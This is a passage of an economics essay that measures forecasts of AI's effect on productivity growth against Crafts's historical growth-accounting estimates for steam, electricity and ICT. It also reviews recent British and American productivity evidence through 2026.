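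Jalava and Pohjola (2008), in *The roles of electricity and ICT in economic growth*, found that ICT contributed three times as much to Finnish growth in 1990–2004 as electricity had in 1920–38. ICT's lead over electricity was larger than in the United States because electricity contributed less in Finland and ICT contributed more.

The Finnish result supports Crafts's ranking, but the threefold gap depends partly on the periods compared, since the ICT years include the worldwide boom and the electricity years include the Depression. The gap also reflects Finland's role as a producer of ICT. Productivity gains in producing ICT accounted for 60% of its contribution in Finland, compared with a quarter in Crafts's American figures for 1974–90. A country that imported most of its ICT equipment would have had much less of this gain.

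### Were expectations of ICT unrealistic?

In 2010 Crafts offered further support for his argument that economists had expected too much of ICT too soon. He estimated that by 2006, after little more than thirty years, ICT had raised American labour productivity by about as much in total as steam had raised British labour productivity between 1760 and 1910. He suggested that societies were getting better at exploiting new technologies, perhaps because of better education, science and capital markets.

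In the 2001 draft, Crafts conceded that ICT had probably not yet matched the spillovers that electricity produced in the 1920s. The later revision greatly reduces the force of this concession. If electricity's spillover was only 0.16 percentage points a year, ICT would have matched it in the late 1990s by causing about a quarter of the increase in TFP growth outside ICT production. The revision also weakens David's argument for patience, because most of the productivity surge that he expected computers to repeat may not have come from electricity.

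## Applying the yardstick to AI

Nearly twenty years after his paper on the Solow paradox, Crafts applied his findings to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). He concluded that steam, electricity and ICT all had large effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. He expected a shorter lag for AI. The University of Sussex's announcement of the article, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), quotes his reasons. He repeated his earlier suggestion that societies were getting better at exploiting new technologies, and added that machine-learning systems should advance rapidly because they improve with use.

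Kishtainy (2025) has since used the comparison in the same way in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the IMF's magazine that cites Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830. AI has contributed modestly to productivity so far, and some people have already declared a new productivity paradox. Kishtainy replies that companies need time to reorganise around any such technology. If ICT is a guide, AI will raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, though perhaps by less than enthusiasts expect.

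The forecast of a shorter lag rests on only three technologies, and it depends on which starting dates we choose. Crafts measured steam's lag from Watt's patent and electricity's from Edison's first sales of power. AI has no such obvious starting point. The field began with a conference in 1956, neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and the design behind today's language models dates from 2017. AI is already much older than electricity was in the 1920s if we count from 1956, but younger than electricity was in 1899 if we count from 2017.

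### A method of invention

Crafts also thought that AI might raise growth for longer than steam or electricity had, because it might be an "invention of a method of invention", an advance that makes research more productive. Steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies but not methods of invention. The economist Zvi Griliches had described hybrid corn in similar terms in 1957, since it was a way of breeding superior corn for each locality rather than a single variety.

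The difference matters because a technology that only makes existing work cheaper stops adding to growth once everyone has adopted it. One that also makes research more productive can keep growth higher for much longer. Crafts argued that the essence of the First Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run, even though productivity grew slowly at the time.

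Growth accounting would largely miss the growth that came from AI helping researchers. If AI helped chemists discover a better battery, the gain would appear as TFP growth in the industries that make and use batteries, with nothing to connect it to AI. But helping researchers does not necessarily make growth permanently faster. Crafts classed ICT as a method of invention too, and its boom lasted only about a decade.

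### Why AI might start from a larger share

Steam and ICT added little to growth at first because they earned small shares of national income. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, argues that by the same arithmetic, AI should add more. In *AI and Productivity*, a lecture at the European Central Bank, Haskel (2025) pointed out that steam capital earned less than 1% of national income for sixty years. Software already earns about 4%, and intangible capital as a whole, which also includes research, designs and brands, earns about 25%. If AI improves all of these, it will affect a much larger share of national income than steam did in those years.

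Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which creates intangible capital, and a downstream sector, which uses it to make everything else. AI raises labour productivity in two ways. The production effect comes from faster TFP growth upstream, as when programmers write better software with the same effort, and corresponds to the TFP contribution in Crafts's comparison. The use effect is capital deepening, as companies across the economy install more of the improved software. The upstream sector also uses its own products, as when programmers use software to write software, which is how the model represents a method of invention.

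In the long run, the extra growth in labour productivity is:

$$\omega\,(g_N - g_C) + \frac{s_R}{s_L}\,(g_N - g_C)$$

Here $g_N - g_C$ is the number of percentage points by which TFP grows faster upstream than downstream. $\omega$ is the upstream sector's share of output, $s_R$ is the share of income earned by intangible capital, and $s_L$ is labour's share. The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect. Bontadini and colleagues set $\omega$ and $s_R$ equal and assume that labour earns 60% of income, which gives these totals in percentage points a year:

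| Output and income share of intangibles | 1-point TFP advantage | 2.5-point advantage | 5-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

For the United States, they choose a share of 15% and an advantage of 2.5 points. This gives a production effect of 0.38 points a year and a use effect of 0.63, for a total of about 1 point. For Europe, which invests less in intangibles and has had slower TFP growth in its software industries, they choose 10% and 1 point. The total is then about 0.3 points a year. A country that imported all its intangible capital would lose the production effect, which is about 40% of the total.

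The model gives no date for reaching these growth rates. In his lecture five months earlier, Haskel offered a "provisional conservative estimate" of 0.24 points for the near term. He got it by doubling the 0.12 points he attributed to the use of big data in the late 2010s.

### Testing the estimate

The American estimate depends heavily on the 2.5-point advantage. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that TFP in the software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in American business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. They attribute the entire 2.6-point increase to generative AI. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than halfway through the second period. The industries they count as software also include cloud computing, data storage and newspaper publishing.

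A change in the statistics may also explain some of the increase. American statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services, with figures starting in 2016, almost exactly where the two periods meet. Such an index tends to raise measured TFP growth in the industry that sells the service and lower it among the businesses that buy it. Bontadini and colleagues mention the change as a problem for comparing countries, but it could also affect their comparison over time. If the advantage were 1 point instead of 2.5, their American estimate would be 0.4.

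Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI's effect is already visible. They calculate that the production and use of software contributed 1.0 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth in 2017–24, half the total, compared with 0.4 points in 2012–17. They adapt Solow's remark to say that the AI age is everywhere, "including in the productivity statistics". However, their calculation counts all software as AI, including payroll systems and online shops. AI could explain at most 0.6 points of the change, and only if no other kind of software contributed more than before. They accept that further research is needed to link the acceleration to AI.

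Their comparison with steam appears to contain a mistake. They say that steam engine production reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared, while software is already at about 4%. In Crafts's 2004 tables, the matching figure is for railway output. Railways used steam engines to carry people and goods, so their output is a poor measure of how much of the economy was making engines. Engine makers presumably had a smaller share, which would strengthen the claim that AI starts from a larger base. But software as a whole is also a poor measure of AI, so we do not know how much larger that base is.

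Capital with a large share adds much to growth only if it also accumulates quickly, which steam capital did not do even in its best decades.

### What AI capital alone might add

Official statistics do not separate AI from other software and equipment, so nobody can yet fill in Crafts's table for AI. A purely illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that the stock of AI capital, meaning the chips, data centres and software that run AI, grows by 40% a year. Its contribution to growth depends on its share of national income:

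$$40\% \times 0.5\% = 0.2 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

$$40\% \times 2\% = 0.8 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

At the lower share, AI would add about as much as steam did in 1830–50. At the higher share, it would add more than the 0.69 points that ICT contributed in 1974–90. The comparison with ICT is a little unfair to AI, because 0.17 of ICT's points came from making computers and semiconductors more efficiently, and the illustration leaves out that kind of gain for AI. ICT capital alone contributed 0.52 points, which AI capital would match at an income share of 1.3%.

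A 2% share is plausible. If AI capital earned the gross return of 68% a year that Oliner and Sichel calculated for a personal computer in 1997, a stock worth about 3% of a year's national income would be enough to reach it.

How fast the share rises depends on prices. Suppose national income grows by 5% a year in money terms. If each unit of AI capital kept earning the same amount, the share would rise from 0.5% to 2% in about five years. If each unit's earnings fell by 20% a year because newer chips and models undercut it, as happened with computers, the same rise would take more than twenty years.

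### Forecasts compared with the historical record

Most forecasts of AI's effect use task accounting, which multiplies the share of work that AI could affect by the part that firms could profitably automate and the cost saved on each task. Haskel breaks down a well-known estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu like this:

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.0006$$

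If wages make up half of income, AI can affect 20% of tasks, and firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks, saving 27% of the cost, then AI adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Bontadini and colleagues put the effect on labour productivity growth at 0.12 points, which is higher because it includes the extra investment that follows. At the other extreme, they cite a 2023 forecast of 3.5 points by the consultancy McKinsey.

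The forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, is closer to the low end. Its November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook* puts AI's contribution to British productivity growth at 0.2 points by the end of the five-year forecast, which the OBR expects to be a smaller boost than ICT provided before 2008. The OBR thought the contribution could reach 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). Haskel has since become the OBR's chair (Alencar, *Healey faces '£11bn hole' as growth slashed and inflation to rise*, 2026).

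The table sets these forecasts among Crafts's historical estimates:

| Forecast or historical estimate | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| AI, lowest task-accounting forecast | 0.12 |
| AI in the UK after five years, OBR | 0.2 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–60 | 0.26 |
| AI in Europe in the long run, Bontadini and colleagues | 0.3 |
| Electricity, United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 (0.41 with the later spillover estimate) |
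| ICT, United States, 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| AI in the UK within ten years, Bloomberg on the OBR's analysis | up to 0.8 |
| AI in the United States in the long run, Bontadini and colleagues | up to 1.0 |
| ICT, United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |
| AI, highest task-accounting forecast | 3.5 |

For the highest forecast to be right, AI would have to add nearly twice as much to growth each year for a decade as ICT did in its best five years. That would be unprecedented, though Crafts's record shows that ICT's contribution was too. Under the lowest forecast, AI would add less to growth than steam did in 1830–60.

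The comparison is somewhat unfair to the low forecasts. Task accounting estimates how much cheaper AI makes a given task, much as Fogel's social saving did for railways, whereas Crafts's totals include everything the new capital earns. It is fairer to compare the TFP part of each. Acemoglu's 0.06 is still well below the 0.27 points that Crafts's 2004 article gives for ICT in 1974–90. But economists at the OECD, also using task accounting, estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by 0.14 to 0.38 points, and ICT's figure falls in the middle of that range.

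### Could AI be a different kind of technology?

The most serious objection to the yardstick is that none of the earlier technologies could replace human labour in general or do research by itself. Steam engines replaced muscle, water and wind, and computers took over calculation and record-keeping, but people still had to do most of the work. Capital embodying the new technology could therefore earn only a small share of income. If AI could do most kinds of work, the share earned by AI capital might far exceed any in Crafts's tables. To continue the illustration, AI capital that grew by 40% a year and earned 20% of national income would add 8 percentage points a year to growth.

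Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, made a version of this objection in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He accepted that AI was probably becoming a general-purpose technology, but argued that it might also become a revolutionary one, comparable to the technologies behind the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution, because sufficiently advanced systems could remove the need for most human labour. On this view, steam, electricity and ICT are the wrong comparison, since all three belong to a single era of economic growth.

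The objection still applies to the estimates from Bontadini and colleagues. Their model includes AI's effect on commercial research and software, but they explicitly leave out the possibility that AI will have revolutionary effects by changing how science is done. Acemoglu leaves it out too.

Kishtainy replies that even machines able to improve themselves might not transform the whole economy, because so much of it is physical. AI would also have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort toddlers. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the economy was far from meeting most of the conditions for runaway growth. But Nordhaus published those tests in 2021, before the current generation of AI. Kishtainy's point about physical work is stronger, because if AI made every office task nearly free, those tasks would earn a smaller share of income, and growth would depend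 more on the work AI could not do.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reply closer to Crafts's history. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and on open-ended work.

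The history of electricity supports this reply, although that delay was partly due to the long life of factory buildings. Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI can reach customers through the computers, internet connections and office software they already have. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. These differences are good reasons to expect a shorter lag, but hospitals, law firms and government departments would still have to reorganise, and equipment is rarely the main obstacle there. If AI systems could manage the reorganisation themselves, the argument from history would be much weaker.

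### The evidence so far

The closest recent equivalent of Crafts's exercise is Batten's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, published in August 2026 on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Batten compared the contributions of British industries to labour productivity growth in 2023–25 with those in 2010–19. In the ICT era, productivity rose first in the industries that produced the technology and later in those that used it, so she looked at the two groups separately.

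The industries that produce the technology now contribute more to productivity growth. Computer programming and consultancy contributed 0.10 percentage points a year in the recent period, up from 0.01. Information services, which include cloud computing, went from reducing productivity growth to adding 0.06 points. The total of 0.16 is close to the 0.17 that Crafts gives for American makers of computers and semiconductors in 1974–90. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Batten measured labour productivity rather than TFP and could not separate AI from the rest of these industries.

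The evidence on users is weaker. Industries where more companies had adopted AI tended to increase their contributions more, but the relationship is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.065$), and adoption explains only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Finance has adopted AI heavily, yet its contribution was negative. Batten stresses that this correlation does not show that AI caused the gains. She also notes that AI adoption can explain only a small part of the recent rise in American productivity growth, which is hard to reconcile with crediting AI for half of it.

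British productivity as a whole may be recovering. Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, used tax data to estimate that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year over the two years to the second quarter of 2026, after falling by 0.7% a year over the previous two years. The main official labour survey shows no recovery, and neither source measures AI's effect on productivity.

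US output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, though, and the increase over the full year was 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), almost the same as the 2.0% average for 2017–24. AI's contribution could still be growing if other sources of growth have weakened, but overall productivity growth shows no acceleration yet.

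Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. Bontadini and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of organisations reported using it in 2024. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, only a quarter of American businesses used it, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. By David's figures, electric motors began to supply more than a quarter of American factories' mechanical power some time between 1904 and the 1920s, before the productivity surge. But those figures count only motors that drove machinery, whereas a company can count as a user of AI if its staff use it for a single task.
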